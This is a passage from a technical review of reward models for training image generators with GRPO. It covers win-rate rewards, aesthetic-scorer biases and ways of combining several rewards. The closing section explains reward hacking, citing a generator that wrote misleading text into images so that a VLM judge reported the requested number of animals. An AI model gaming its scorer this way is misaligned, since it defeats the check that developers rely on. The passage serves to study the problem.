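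The reward model trained without CrossPairs did only slightly worse in best-of-N, but much worse in reinforcement learning. Su and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with DiffusionNFT on Pick-a-Pic prompts. With the reward model trained on CrossPairs, the GenEval score reached 61.5% after 50 iterations. Without CrossPairs, the score fell from about 46% at iteration 10 to about 39% at iteration 50.

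The 61.5% is evidence that one reward is better than another, but it isn't a strong score for this generator. Liu and colleagues measured 63% for the same generator with ordinary sampling, before any reinforcement learning. Su and colleagues deliberately used only 10 sampling steps and left out guidance, a standard technique that strengthens the prompt's influence.

### Scoring by comparison within a group

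Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's scores, as GRPO does, can amplify noise in the scorer. This affects preference models because they often give similar images nearly equal scores. Suppose four images score 3.02, 3.01, 3.00 and 2.99. The Bradley-Terry formula gives only a 50.7% probability that a person would choose the first over the last. But dividing by the standard deviation of 0.011 produces advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

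Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an "illusory advantage". They show that, before clipping and the KL penalty, the size of the update is proportional to $1/\sigma_r$, where $\sigma_r$ is the spread of the group's rewards. A small spread therefore magnifies the reward model's biases as well as its noise. They blame this magnification for the oversaturated colours that appeared when they trained on HPSv2.

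Their method replaces the score with a win rate. A judge compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

$$w_i = \frac{\text{number of images that } i \text{ beats}}{G-1}$$

If the judge ranks four images consistently, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. These are much further apart than the original scores, and Wang and colleagues argue that this makes training more stable.

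However, the method still divides by the group's standard deviation, which is now 0.373, so the advantages are again +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. GRPO therefore still trains strongly on a trivial difference when it uses win rates, as long as the judge picks a winner.

Win rates do remove the effect of uneven gaps between scores. If the first image had scored 3.10, its advantage would be +1.71 and the second image's −0.34, so training would discourage the second-best image. With win rates, the second image's advantage stays at +0.45. This protects against a reward model that greatly overrates one image, but it also discards the size of the gap when one image really is much better.

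The other change is the judge, which takes both images as input at once. Wang and colleagues used the version of UnifiedReward from *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), which writes out its reasoning before it answers. To separate the effects of the two changes, they also trained on win rates calculated from UnifiedReward's ordinary scores. The table shows the results for FLUX.1-dev. UniGenBench is their own instruction-following benchmark, scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the runs used ImageReward for training.

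| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | ImageReward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 62.9 | 1.27 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 59.3 | 1.34 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 1.38 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 68.1 | 1.39 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.5 | 70.5 | 1.44 |

Switching from scores to win rates added less than a point on each benchmark, and most of the improvement came from the new judge. Wang and colleagues still consider the win rates the main stabilising factor, because using them greatly reduced the drift towards dark images seen with UnifiedReward's ordinary scores. Their evidence for this reduction is a set of example images rather than a measurement. In the HPSv2 row, training on a preference score made the generator worse at following prompts, a weakness that Su and colleagues found in a different way.

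The method also tolerated some random errors. When Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the judge's decisions during training, the UniGenBench score fell only to 67.9. They say people disagree about images at roughly this rate, but HPSv2's annotators disagreed on about 22% of pairs and ImageReward's on about 35%.

Comparing every pair takes more computation. A group of 8 images has 28 pairs, and a group of 16 has 120. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it increased the time to compute the rewards for one training step from 3 seconds to 7 with groups of 8, and from 5 seconds to 22 with groups of 16. A group of 24, the size Flow-GRPO uses, would need 276 comparisons for every prompt.

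## Scoring aesthetic quality

A preference model scores an image's looks and its match with the prompt together. Other scorers ignore the prompt and rate only how the image looks, which can mean three different things:

- **Technical quality** covers sharpness, noise, contrast and accurate colour. A crisp photo of a dull car park has plenty of it.
- **Plausibility** means that the things in the picture make physical sense. A crisp portrait with six fingers on one hand fails here.
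- **Beauty or style** covers composition, light and mood, and depends on who is looking. A blurred photo can be beautiful.

Developers often combine visual appeal and technical quality in one reward. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes an aesthetic reward that covers texture as well as composition and lighting, and a portrait reward that covers both correct anatomy and facial attractiveness. With a mixed reward, a generator could score higher by drawing a more attractive face without fixing a malformed hand.

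### Raters of technical quality

Engineers use quality-rating models to check compressed or restored images. These models are trained on scores from people. *Q-SiT* (2025) notes that a score such as 3.457 out of 5 comes from combining many people's ratings, not from a single annotator.

DeQA-Score, introduced in *Teaching Large Language Models to Regress Accurate Image Quality Scores* (2025), is a VLM that predicts how people's ratings of an image would spread over five levels, from bad (1) to excellent (5). The score is the average level, weighted by probability. If the model gives 10% to poor, 30% to fair, 50% to good and 10% to excellent, the image scores 3.6. The model was trained on people's ratings of ordinary photographs, including smartphone pictures, and of photographs that software had damaged. MANIQA, a 2022 model, also scores a single image. One of its main training sets, PIPAL,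 is based on people's comparisons of image patches that software had distorted or restored.

A network trained on ratings of photographs learns little about plausibility, because cameras don't introduce errors such as six-fingered hands. It also learns little about divided taste. DeQA-Score assumes that ratings follow a bell curve, which *Revisiting MLLM Based Image Quality Assessment* (2025) identifies as a source of error. If half the raters love a photo and half dislike it, the curve peaks in the middle, even though hardly any raters gave it a middle score.

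### The LAION aesthetic predictor

The best-known model for scoring beauty is the LAION aesthetic predictor, which Christoph Schuhmann, the founder of the non-profit LAION, released in 2022. It uses a small network to turn CLIP's vector for the image into a score from 1 to 10. It doesn't use the prompt, so in Su and colleagues' terms the score consists entirely of $b(x)$.

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced where its training scores came from:

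| Training set | Images | Who rated them | Ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 contest photographs | Members of an English-language photography site | 210 |
| SAC | 146,372 AI-generated images | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 images from the web | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1.5 |

Fifty people gave 87% of the ratings in SAC. The AVA ratings come from themed contests, so each measures how good a photo was for its theme. Photos on themes such as fear tended to get lower scores, and photos that voters disagreed about were often unconventional. Schuhmann trained the predictor on average scores, which hide this disagreement. He chose the network and the mix of data by looking at the results himself.

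Taylor and colleagues then had the predictor score 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 reached 6.5, a common cut-off for high quality. Of these, 72 were oil paintings and 60 were Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the museum's Egyptian or Islamic departments, or from its department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. This may be partly because those collections contain many three-dimensional objects, but scores also differed sharply among paintings. The predictor gave at least 6.5 to 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted realistic city scenes, but to only one of 762 by Picasso and none of 4,968 abstract paintings.

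Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor mostly measures photorealism. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, found something similar by altering 210 real photographs of faces. Lightening and darkening the skin both lowered the score, and making the same change to the rest of the photo lowered it by about as much. The predictor had seemed to score darker skin higher on AI-generated faces, but on real faces the effect reversed and shrank to less than a sixth of its size, so a bias measured only on generated faces may not be real.

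### Requests that conflict with beauty

Users sometimes want an unattractive image, such as a deliberately ugly poster, a child's drawing or a dull security-camera still. Suppose a generator produces four versions of the still, and the aesthetic predictor scores them 6, 5.5, 5 and 3.5. The grainy, badly lit one that looks most like security footage gets the lowest score. GRPO gives that image an advantage of −1.60 and the most cinematic one +1.07, so training moves the generator away from what the user asked for.

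Checking that an image matches its prompt doesn't necessarily stop the aesthetic reward from changing the image's style. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) still uses the LAION predictor, but counts the aesthetic score only if the image's CLIP similarity to the prompt is high enough. This would stop a generator from replacing a car park with a pretty beach, but a cinematic car park could pass the check as easily as a grainy one.

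Some preference models give lower scores to images that follow the prompt, even though they take the prompt as input. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, took 300 ordinary captions and used a VLM to add requests for flaws such as murky light, clashing colours or a gloomy mood. They generated one image from each original caption and one from its altered version, then used each scorer to judge which image fitted the altered caption better. They took the correct answers from a large VLM that agreed closely with human raters.

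In a second test, they edited pictures of happy people to look angry, fearful or sad, changing as little else as possible. The scorer had to prefer the edited picture when the prompt described the negative emotion. The table shows how often three scorers were right. BLIP, the network ImageReward is built on, has no preference training.

| Scorer | Requested flaws | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
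| BLIP | 97% | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| ImageReward | 76% | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 38% | 19% | 32% | 44% |

HPSv3 did worse than chance on every test. In the first test, the unattractive image was nearly always the right answer, so the scores mainly show how often each scorer chose that image. BLIP's results suggest that the captions weren't too hard to understand.

The problem also appears with real photographs. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain or extreme exposure, and wrote a prompt describing the content and style of each. They then generated a clean image of the same content from a prompt that left out the style. HPSv3 still scored the clean image higher when both were judged against the full prompt, by an average of 5.9 points on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. The gap was 13.2 points for photographs that imitated worn analogue film, probably the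 closest category to a security-camera still.

Generators can learn the same preference. Xue and colleagues' version of FLUX.1-dev, trained on HPS-v2.1 and CLIP scores, drew happy faces better than the original (0.61 against 0.50, by BLIP score) but angry ones much worse (0.27 against 0.51). The damage varies with the reward. A Stable Diffusion model trained on PickScore did not fail significantly more often than its base model when prompts asked for flaws.

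Optimizing images for a reward model can produce attractive faces even when the prompt specifies unattractive ones. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, used the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted each image's starting noise to raise its HPSv2.1 score. With the generator PixArt-α, the average attractiveness predicted by a separate network rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward rose from 0.284 to 0.348 even though the images stopped matching the prompt.

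This bias probably starts with the human raters. Mannering and colleagues had 47 participants rank faces that they believed were all AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Even among the real photographs, participants tended to rank faces they found attractive higher, including when asked only about image quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference. The LAION predictor, which was not trained on pairwise choices, showed no clear link with attractiveness in their tests.

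### Comparing with chosen paintings

Designers can instead decide openly whose taste the reward should follow. *Training AI to Paint with Code* (Narreddi, March 2026) describes training a language model to paint by writing code. Given a request such as a peach hibiscus in watercolour, the model writes a program that draws it. Another program runs the code, a judge scores the picture, and GRPO updates the model.

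The first reward combined nine signals, including checks on the code, HPSv3 and several VLM scores from 0 to 10. It levelled off at about 0.65, and every picture showed the same flat, clip-art flower with five rounded petals. Narreddi found two main causes. Five of the judges' scores correlated with each other at 0.85 to 0.95, so they measured nearly the same thing. The signal for code length, which made up almost a third of the total reward, had reached its maximum by step 30 and no longer distinguished between pictures.

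The 0-to-10 scores also clustered near zero. GRPO rescales a narrow range, but it can't recover differences between images that the judge scored the same. Vision-language models have long been poor at using such scales. When *Q-Bench+* (2024) asked two early models to rate image quality from 1 to 5, 84% of the ratings were 5.

Narreddi therefore switched to comparisons. He sorted 1,664 generated images by hand into "love", "okay" and "nope", and built a pool of 581 reference paintings from them, including 117 rated "love". The judge compares each new picture with two references drawn at random and decides each time which is the better hibiscus watercolour. The share of comparisons the new picture wins makes up 60% of the reward. HPSv3 makes up 30%, and two simple code checks make up the remaining 10%.

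The next run's score reached 0.65 three times faster and kept rising, while the programs shrank from 13,500 tokens to under 2,000. The two rewards measure different things, so equal scores don't mean equally good paintings. Narreddi also made several changes at once, including tripling the weight of HPSv3, so the comparisons may not account for all of the improvement. The random references add some noise, since a good picture can lose to two excellent ones while a worse picture beats two weak ones.

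### Krea 2

Krea, which makes image-generation tools, set out to build a generator with many styles instead of one polished default. In *Krea 2 Technical Report* (June 2026), Lee, Millon and colleagues argue that aesthetic and quality filters introduce biases, because blur can be deliberate. They use such filters on the training data only to remove extremely poor images.

Krea's reinforcement learning uses a GRPO-style method with four rewards: general aesthetics, prompt following, text rendering, and artifacts and structure. The aesthetic reward drives most of the training. Krea tried two versions of it, a Bradley-Terry model that scores one image at a time and a VLM that compares two. The VLM could make better use of reasoning, but the order of the images could bias its judgments. Krea chose the Bradley-Terry model because it offered the best balance of quality and speed for scoring large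 numbers of images.

A separate artifact reward scores plausibility. When Krea trained only on aesthetics and prompt following, the generator could learn to produce images that otherwise looked fine but had extra fingers, malformed limbs or distorted text. People notice these errors at once, but general-purpose VLM judges often miss them.

Krea's project aims for varied styles but relies mainly on a single aesthetic score. Much of the variety comes from a separate language model that expands short prompts into detailed ones. The language model's reward includes a bonus when the images in a group look different from each other, as measured by DINOv3, a network that represents images as vectors. When Krea gradually reduced this bonus, the images quickly became less varied, so Krea kept it throughout training. Users can also supply pictures in the style they want, which helps when a preference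 is hard to put into words. The report gives no figures for how much each reward contributed.

### Testing for a style nobody asked for

A scorer or critic can pass on a style even when it is meant to correct something else. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) studies this in a method that trains on written corrections instead of rewards. Suppose the prompt is "four brown monkeys" and the image shows three. A VLM critic writes a fuller prompt that stresses the number four, and training teaches the generator to respond to the original prompt as it would to the fuller one. But the critic also adds other details, such as a mossy log and golden sunset light. With the usual critic, 59% to 74% of the rewritten prompts contained a setting or lighting that nobody had requested.

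To measure how much of a critic's stylistic bias reaches the generator, the researchers told the critic to add warm sunset light to every prompt it rewrote, then counted sunsets in images generated from ordinary test prompts. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the share of images with sunsets rose from 2.2% before training to 82% after. Critics biased towards cold light or vintage film also passed those styles to the generator. A checklist based on the original prompt can miss this change because it has no question about lighting.

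Their fix, Hindsight Twins, uses two versions of the critic's text. One describes four monkeys on a log at sunset and the other describes three monkeys on the same log at sunset. Training moves the generator towards

$$v^{*} = v(c) + \lambda\, w\,\big[v(r) - v(\tilde r)\big]$$

where $v$ is the predicted direction of travel, $c$ is the user's prompt, $r$ is the corrected text and $\tilde r$ is its twin with the mistake left in. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction, and $w$ makes it stronger at the noisy steps, where the layout forms. The log and the sunset appear in both texts, so they largely cancel, much as an image's beauty cancels in CrossPairs. With the same sunset-loving critic, only 2.4% of the images had sunset light, and the GenEval 2 score rose from 19.6 to 30.2.

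A developer could test a reward the same way, by making a judge score sunsets slightly higher, training a generator on its scores, and counting the sunsets in the generator's images before and after training.

### Can taste be one number?

Guo and colleagues argue that a single aesthetic score shouldn't represent everyone's taste. They accept that an average taste exists as a statistic, but object to training models to favor it over what a particular user asks for. They compare the score to a step count, a simple number that can replace the richer goal it was meant to serve. HPSv3's training data already reflected a narrower range of taste, because annotators' choices counted only after they reached 80% agreement with professional artists.

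Comparisons, reference pictures and user-specific rewards are the usual proposals for making taste trainable. Comparisons alone are a weak solution, because HPSv3 learned from more than a million of them and still failed the tests above. They make judgments easier to collect but don't settle whose judgments to use. Narreddi's references do settle this, but each pool fits only one kind of picture, so a collection of hibiscus watercolours can't help to judge an ugly poster.

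There is some evidence that tuning a model to a narrower, openly chosen taste does less harm. FLUX.1 Krea, an earlier generator that Krea tuned to its own team's taste, followed requests for unattractive images better than the other FLUX models Guo and colleagues tested. But it also started from a version with no earlier aesthetic training, which may explain the difference.

GRPO needs one number per image, and even a set of comparisons is reduced to a win rate. The objection to a single aesthetic score is therefore strongest against using the same standard for every prompt and user. Fitting the reward to one person's past choices solves only part of the problem. Someone who usually picks sunsets may still want a dull security-camera image, so the reward must also depend on the prompt.

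## Combining several rewards

GRPO needs one number for each image, but no single reward covers everything a user wants. A counting rule ignores the lighting, and a preference model's score may barely depend on which side of the plate the cup is on. Training on one reward can also worsen qualities it doesn't measure. *Flow-OPD* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the released Flow-GRPO models, each trained on one reward. Training on PickScore raised the model's PickScore from 21.64 to 23.19 but lowered its GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.51.

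### Adding the scores

The simplest combination is a weighted sum,

$$R_i = \sum_m w_m\, r_{m,i}$$

where $r_{m,i}$ is the score of image $i$ on reward $m$ and $w_m$ is that reward's weight.

Suppose the prompt asks for four cups. Image A shows four, so its count score is 1, and its preference score is 21. Image B is prettier but shows only three, so its count score is 0 and its preference score is 23. With equal weights, the totals are 22 for A and 23 for B, so training favours the image with the wrong count.

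GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so adding a constant to every score has no effect. Preference scores being around 21 while count scores stop at 1 is therefore not a problem in itself. The ranking depends on the gap between the images, which is 2 points for preference and 1 for the count, so B wins. If a developer divides the preference score by 25 to bring it near the 0-to-1 range, the totals become 1.84 for A and 0.92 for B, and A wins easily. The rescaling reverses the ranking even though the developer hasn't changed their mind about how much a missing cup matters.

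Adding rewards with different ranges can give them unintended weights. For example, *Consolidating Reinforcement Learning for Multimodal Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) trains on the sum of three scores: UnifiedReward, which ranges from 0 to 1, HPSv3, which ranges from about 0 to 2, and CLIP, which typically falls between 0.2 and 0.4. The CLIP score is meant to stabilise training and limit reward hacking, but over these ranges it can change the total only a tenth as much as HPSv3 can. Kao and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting their weights to human choices.

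Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-R1*, used a plain average to train Janus-Pro-7B, a model that writes a plan for the image and then draws it token by token. Their final reward has three parts:

- HPS, a human-preference score.
- A detector score. For prompts with a spatial relation, it is 60% position and 40% the share of requested objects found. For prompts with numbers, it is the share of objects with the right count.
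- A question score, the average probability that a second network answers "yes" to questions such as "a red dog?".

They also tried a fourth reward, a VLM trained to judge whether the image matches the whole prompt. The table shows T2I-CompBench scores for different combinations of rewards.

| Rewards used | Colour | Shape | Texture | Spatial | Complex prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.636 | 0.353 | 0.494 | 0.206 | 0.356 |
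| HPS | 0.813 | 0.605 | 0.731 | 0.238 | 0.390 |
| Detector | 0.742 | 0.514 | 0.649 | 0.304 | 0.387 |
| Questions | 0.817 | 0.602 | 0.731 | 0.297 | 0.405 |
| Whole-prompt judge | 0.782 | 0.564 | 0.701 | 0.330 | 0.396 |
| HPS + detector | 0.821 | 0.607 | 0.744 | 0.319 | 0.401 |
| HPS + detector + questions | 0.813 | 0.585 | 0.724 | 0.338 | 0.399 |
| All four | 0.760 | 0.574 | 0.690 | 0.280 | 0.392 |

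HPS is strong on colour and weak on position, and the detector is the reverse. Together they beat either one alone in every column. Adding the whole-prompt judge to the other three rewards lowered every score, although that judge had the best spatial result of any single reward. It isn't clear from the experiment why the scores fell.

Two rewards also did better than three in four of these five columns. Jiang and colleagues chose three because eight graduate students ranked images by visual appeal alone, and images from the model trained with three rewards averaged 2.06 points out of 3, slightly more than the 1.94 for two. Two of the rewards, each used alone, scored 1.78 and 0.22, but the paper's table and appendix are inconsistent about which rewards these were.

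### Standardising each reward first

To stop the widest scale from dominating, a developer can turn each reward into its own advantage before adding:

$$A_i = \sum_m w_m\, \frac{r_{m,i} - \mu_m}{\sigma_m}$$

Here $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$ are the mean and standard deviation of reward $m$ within the group. In a group containing only A and B, A gets +1 for the count and −1 for preference, and B gets the opposite. With equal weights they tie at zero. If the count has three times the weight, A wins by +2 to −2. A would also win the raw sum at that weight, by 24 to 23. The result for the same two images has been a win for B, a tie or a win for A, depending on the scale and the weights, and neither was chosen by deciding how much beauty would make up for a missing cup.

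*GDPO* (2026) introduced separate standardisation for language models, for a different reason. When GRPO standardises only the total reward, it can erase the difference between a small success and a large one. Suppose two images are scored on two yes-or-no rewards. If one image passes one check and the other passes none, the totals are 1 and 0. If one passes both and the other passes none, the totals are 2 and 0. Standardising the totals gives ±1 in both cases, while standardising each reward before adding gives ±1 in the first case and ±2 in the second. GDPO then rescales the sums across the whole batch so that extra rewards don't make the updates larger. *Multi-GRPO* (2025) applies separate standardisation to image generation.

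This method's weakness is that it gives a trivial difference as much influence as a large one. If the preference scores were 21.99 and 22.01, A and B would still tie, because a meaningless lead of 0.02 would cancel a correct count. This is the "illusory advantage" that Wang and colleagues describe, but it now occurs within each reward. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) also concludes that dividing by the spread for each prompt makes reward hacking easier.

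Equal weights don't give the rewards quite equal influence either. If only one image in a group of 24 has the right count, its standardised count score is +4.8, which few preference scores will match. If half the images have the right count, each correct image gets only +1.

Ban and colleagues standardise each reward over the whole batch of prompts instead of within the group. If preference scores in the batch had a spread of 1, the lead would stay at 0.02 and A would win.

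### Gates and vetoes

Some requirements should come before others. Multiplying the scores gives no credit for beauty unless the count is right:

$$R_i = r_{\text{count},i} \times r_{\text{pref},i}$$

A now scores 21 and B scores 0, and multiplying the preference scores by a positive number cannot reverse the order. But the preference score has to be positive. If A's preference score were −1, its product would be −1, and B, which has the wrong count, would score higher with 0.

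A strict gate also discards information. When every image in a group has the wrong count, all the rewards are zero and the generator learns nothing from the group, even about beauty. If the detector misses a cup in the best image, that image also gets zero. A softer gate reduces these problems by lowering the score instead of setting it to zero. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* uses a similar method in its prompt-matching judge, which caps the score of any image that fails the most important criteria, such as the presence and number of objects.

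Gates can depend on the prompt as well as the image. For example, Ban and colleagues count their questions about unwanted content only for strict prompts. A language model labeled 3,140 of about 10,000 training prompts strict, and it agreed with human labels on strict versus not strict for 89.5% of the checked prompts. Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the trained FLUX.2-dev to the original 64.2% of the time with the gate, and 60.5% when the questions applied to every prompt. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the gate made almost no difference (56.2% with it, 55.6% without).

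They also built detectors for two faults that appeared during training: garbled text nobody requested, and photographic images for prompts that asked for another style. A detector's verdict enters as a veto on the standardised preference score $z$:

$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

If a detector finds a fault, $v$ is 1 and a positive preference score drops to zero. A negative score stays as it is. An image without the fault earns nothing extra, so the generator can't earn reward just by avoiding faults. Ban and colleagues got a win rate of 63.5% with the veto and 52.6% when they added the detectors' outputs as an ordinary reward instead. The version without detectors reached 64.2%, so the veto worked better than the added reward but not clearly better than using no detectors.

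### Sending each prompt to its own scorer

Counting prompts and sign-writing prompts need different checks, so another option is to choose the scorer by prompt:

$$R_i = r_{k(c)}(x_i, c)$$

where $k(c)$ is the scorer for prompt $c$. GRPO compares images only within one prompt, so the scorers never have to share a scale. The mixtures of coloured shapes and ordinary prompts worked this way.

With routing, the share of prompts that each scorer receives acts as its weight. If only a detector scores the counting prompts, the reward on those prompts does not discourage ugly images. *Flow-Map GRPO* (2026) therefore combines routing with a weighted sum. Half of its prompts ask for written text and get 70% of their reward from a text reader and 30% from PickScore. The other half get their reward from PickScore alone.

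DiffusionNFT's released recipe changes the mix of rewards during training. It trains on PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore throughout, adds the GenEval reward with its own prompts in the second of five stages, and adds a text reward in the fourth. Ban and colleagues tried this recipe on FLUX.2-dev with 30 steps per stage, and Gemini preferred the result to the original model only 29% of the time. This is weak evidence about the full recipe, because DiffusionNFT trained a different generator for more than ten times as many steps.

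### Distilling specialists into one model

A developer can also avoid combining rewards altogether, by training a separate specialist on each one and then teaching a single model to imitate them. This second stage is called distillation. In Flow-OPD, the student model generates an image for a prompt, and the specialist for that kind of prompt predicts the direction of travel at each noisy step along the way. Training reduces the squared difference between the two predictions:

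$$L = w(t)\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t,c) - v_{k(c)}(x_t,c) \rVert^2$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the student's prediction, $v_{k(c)}$ is the specialist's, and $w(t)$ is a weight that depends on the noise level. The student gets guidance at every step instead of one reward at the end. On all prompts, a further penalty keeps the student close to a fourth model, which was trained for visual quality.

Fang and colleagues compared this with ordinary GRPO using a 3:1:1 weighted sum of the GenEval, text and PickScore rewards. In the table, DeQA is the technical-quality score.

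| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | Text | DeQA | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 0.59 | 4.07 | 21.64 |
| GenEval specialist | 0.94 | 0.65 | 4.01 | 21.53 |
| Text specialist | 0.64 | 0.92 | 4.06 | 21.69 |
| PickScore specialist | 0.51 | 0.69 | 4.22 | 23.19 |
| 3:1:1 mixture | 0.73 | 0.83 | 4.33 | 21.84 |
| 3:1:1 mixture, merged start | 0.84 | 0.86 | 4.18 | 21.87 |
| Distilled, merged start | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4.31 | 23.05 |

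The distilled model nearly matched each specialist at its own task. It also did better on measures that none of the rewards used. Its numeracy score on T2I-CompBench++ was 0.684, against 0.639 for the mixture and 0.593 for the original.

Comparing the distilled model's 0.93 on GenEval with the mixture's 0.73 is not quite fair, because the distilled model started from the specialists' merged weights. From the same start, the mixture reached 0.84, so the better starting point accounts for about half of the gap. When the distilled model started instead from ordinary training on the specialists' images, it still reached 0.91 on GenEval, but its PickScore was only 21.83. Distillation also requires training every specialist first.

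Fang and colleagues go further and call mixing rewards "fundamentally unscalable". In their tests, the GenEval score fell from 0.94 to 0.89, 0.82 and 0.73 as they added text, PickScore and DeQA rewards one by one. They blame conflicting updates, but each addition also dilutes the GenEval reward. (The paper reports the same GenEval and text scores for this four-reward mixture as for the 3:1:1 mixture of three, so it is unclear whether the 3:1:1 mixture included DeQA.) I think "fundamentally unscalable" is too strong, since Zheng and colleagues' single model scored above 0.9 on both GenEval and text without specialists.

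A distilled student learns the specialists' flaws along with their skills. Routing each prompt to one specialist also doesn't settle how to handle a prompt that asks for both an exact number of objects and a sign with long text.

### Aiming for the Pareto frontier

One image dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. The images that no other image dominates form the Pareto frontier. A and B are both on it, because each scores higher than the other on one reward. An image with scores of 0 and 21 is not, since both dominate it. This test needs no weights and doesn't depend on the rewards' scales, but it doesn't rank A and B against each other.

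Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, use the frontier as a target. They generate 50 images for each prompt with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo and use the scores on the frontier as that prompt's targets, so prompts where high scores are hard to reach get lower targets. During training, optimal transport, a method for matching two sets of points at the lowest total cost, pairs dominated images with points on the frontier. The update then reduces the squared distance between their scores. This distance depends on each reward's units, so scale matters again. The method also backpropagates through the reward models, so it can't use a plain object count.

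Ba and colleagues started with four rewards. CLIP predicted human choices 60% of the time, HPS 73%, and two stronger models, ICT and HP, about 88%. ICT and one of the two test sets come from their earlier work. During training, GPT-4o checked the images for signs of damage and removed the weaker rewards. The table shows how often each trained model's images scored higher than the original model's on both stronger rewards, higher on all four, and lower on all four.

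| Training | Better on ICT and HP | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Four rewards, equal weights | 26.6% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| ICT, HP, CLIP, HPS at 4:4:1:1 | 29.5% | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Pareto method | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

HP alone beat all four weighted sums in the first two columns, so adding weaker rewards to a good one made the results worse on these measures. In a blind test with 300 prompts, ten annotators preferred the Pareto model's images to those of a model trained on a 2:3:2:3 mixture 80% of the time, and to those of a model trained on HP alone 61% of the time.

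The comparison doesn't include a weighted sum of only ICT and HP. The Pareto method dropped the weak rewards while the sums kept them, so some of its lead may come from dropping them. The matching does seem to help, since removing it lowered the first figure from 48.0% to 18.2%.

### What developers use

Most published recipes simply add the rewards together. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) uses an aesthetic reward model and a prompt-matching reward model with Flow-GRPO. *Think-Then-Generate* (2026) sums weighted scores for aesthetics, physical consistency and meaning. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) combines a rule-based reward, such as the GenEval check, with the image's CLIP similarity to a reference picture, using a single weight to balance the two.

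*Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (2026) scales HPSv2, UnifiedReward, a text reader and Flow-GRPO's detector reward to the range 0 to 1 and averages them. Each batch has 32 prompts with 16 images each. Training runs for 500 steps at low resolution, then 100 at a higher one to improve long text. The shared range doesn't give the rewards equal influence, because one may vary across the whole range among images for the same prompt while another barely changes.

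Qwen's developers adjust the weights of their prompt-matching, aesthetic and portrait rewards for different categories of image. They then distil separate specialist models for generating and editing images into one model. The model's rating for image generation rose by 78 points in a public arena where users compare images. Chen and colleagues report no combination of rewards for BLIP3o-NEXT, and describe balancing image quality, instruction following and human preference as an open problem.

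### Better target or more faults?

Averaging reduces error only if the scorers make different mistakes. Suppose $K$ scorers measure the same quality, each with error variance $s^2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$. The average has error variance

$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

Averaging four scorers with independent errors reduces the error variance to a quarter of a single scorer's, but only to 85% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Four preference models trained on similar votes may share a bias toward glossy faces, which averaging does not remove. This is one reason ensembles only partly prevent exploitation.

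Combining rewards that measure different things can help much more. In Ban and colleagues' tests, training on preference alone gave a 50.7% win rate over the original model, training on the prompt checklist alone gave 36.6%, and training on both gave 58.9%. The final model, which averages the weights of the runs with and without the veto, gained 69 points in blind votes on the Arena leaderboard, equivalent to winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the original. This test is favourable because the preference model was trained on votes from the same leaderboard. Each result comes from a single training run.

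A developer can check whether a reward is worth including by removing it and retraining, but must measure the result with a metric that isn't part of the combined reward. Deganutti and colleagues removed each of the three groups of terms in their graphic-design reward, and the overall score fell every time. That score includes the removed terms, so a drop was likely whether or not the designs got worse.

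## Reward hacking and the defences against it

In 2023, Black and colleagues trained a generator on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals. LLaVA, an early VLM, described each image, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. The generator learned to raise this reward without drawing the right number of animals. In one image it drew eight turtles and wrote "sixx ttutttas" above them, which led LLaVA to report the requested number. Researchers already knew that written words can mislead a vision model, but nobody had designed this attack. Some early images probably contained letter-like marks that earned slightly more reward, and training made such marks more common.

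### Errors, trade-offs and hacking

Ordinary scorer errors, such as missing a cup behind a teapot, mostly slow learning down. Reward hacking begins when the scorer's errors favour a particular kind of image and training makes that kind more common. For example, LLaVA can be misled by numbers written in an image, but this hardly mattered until a generator started writing them.

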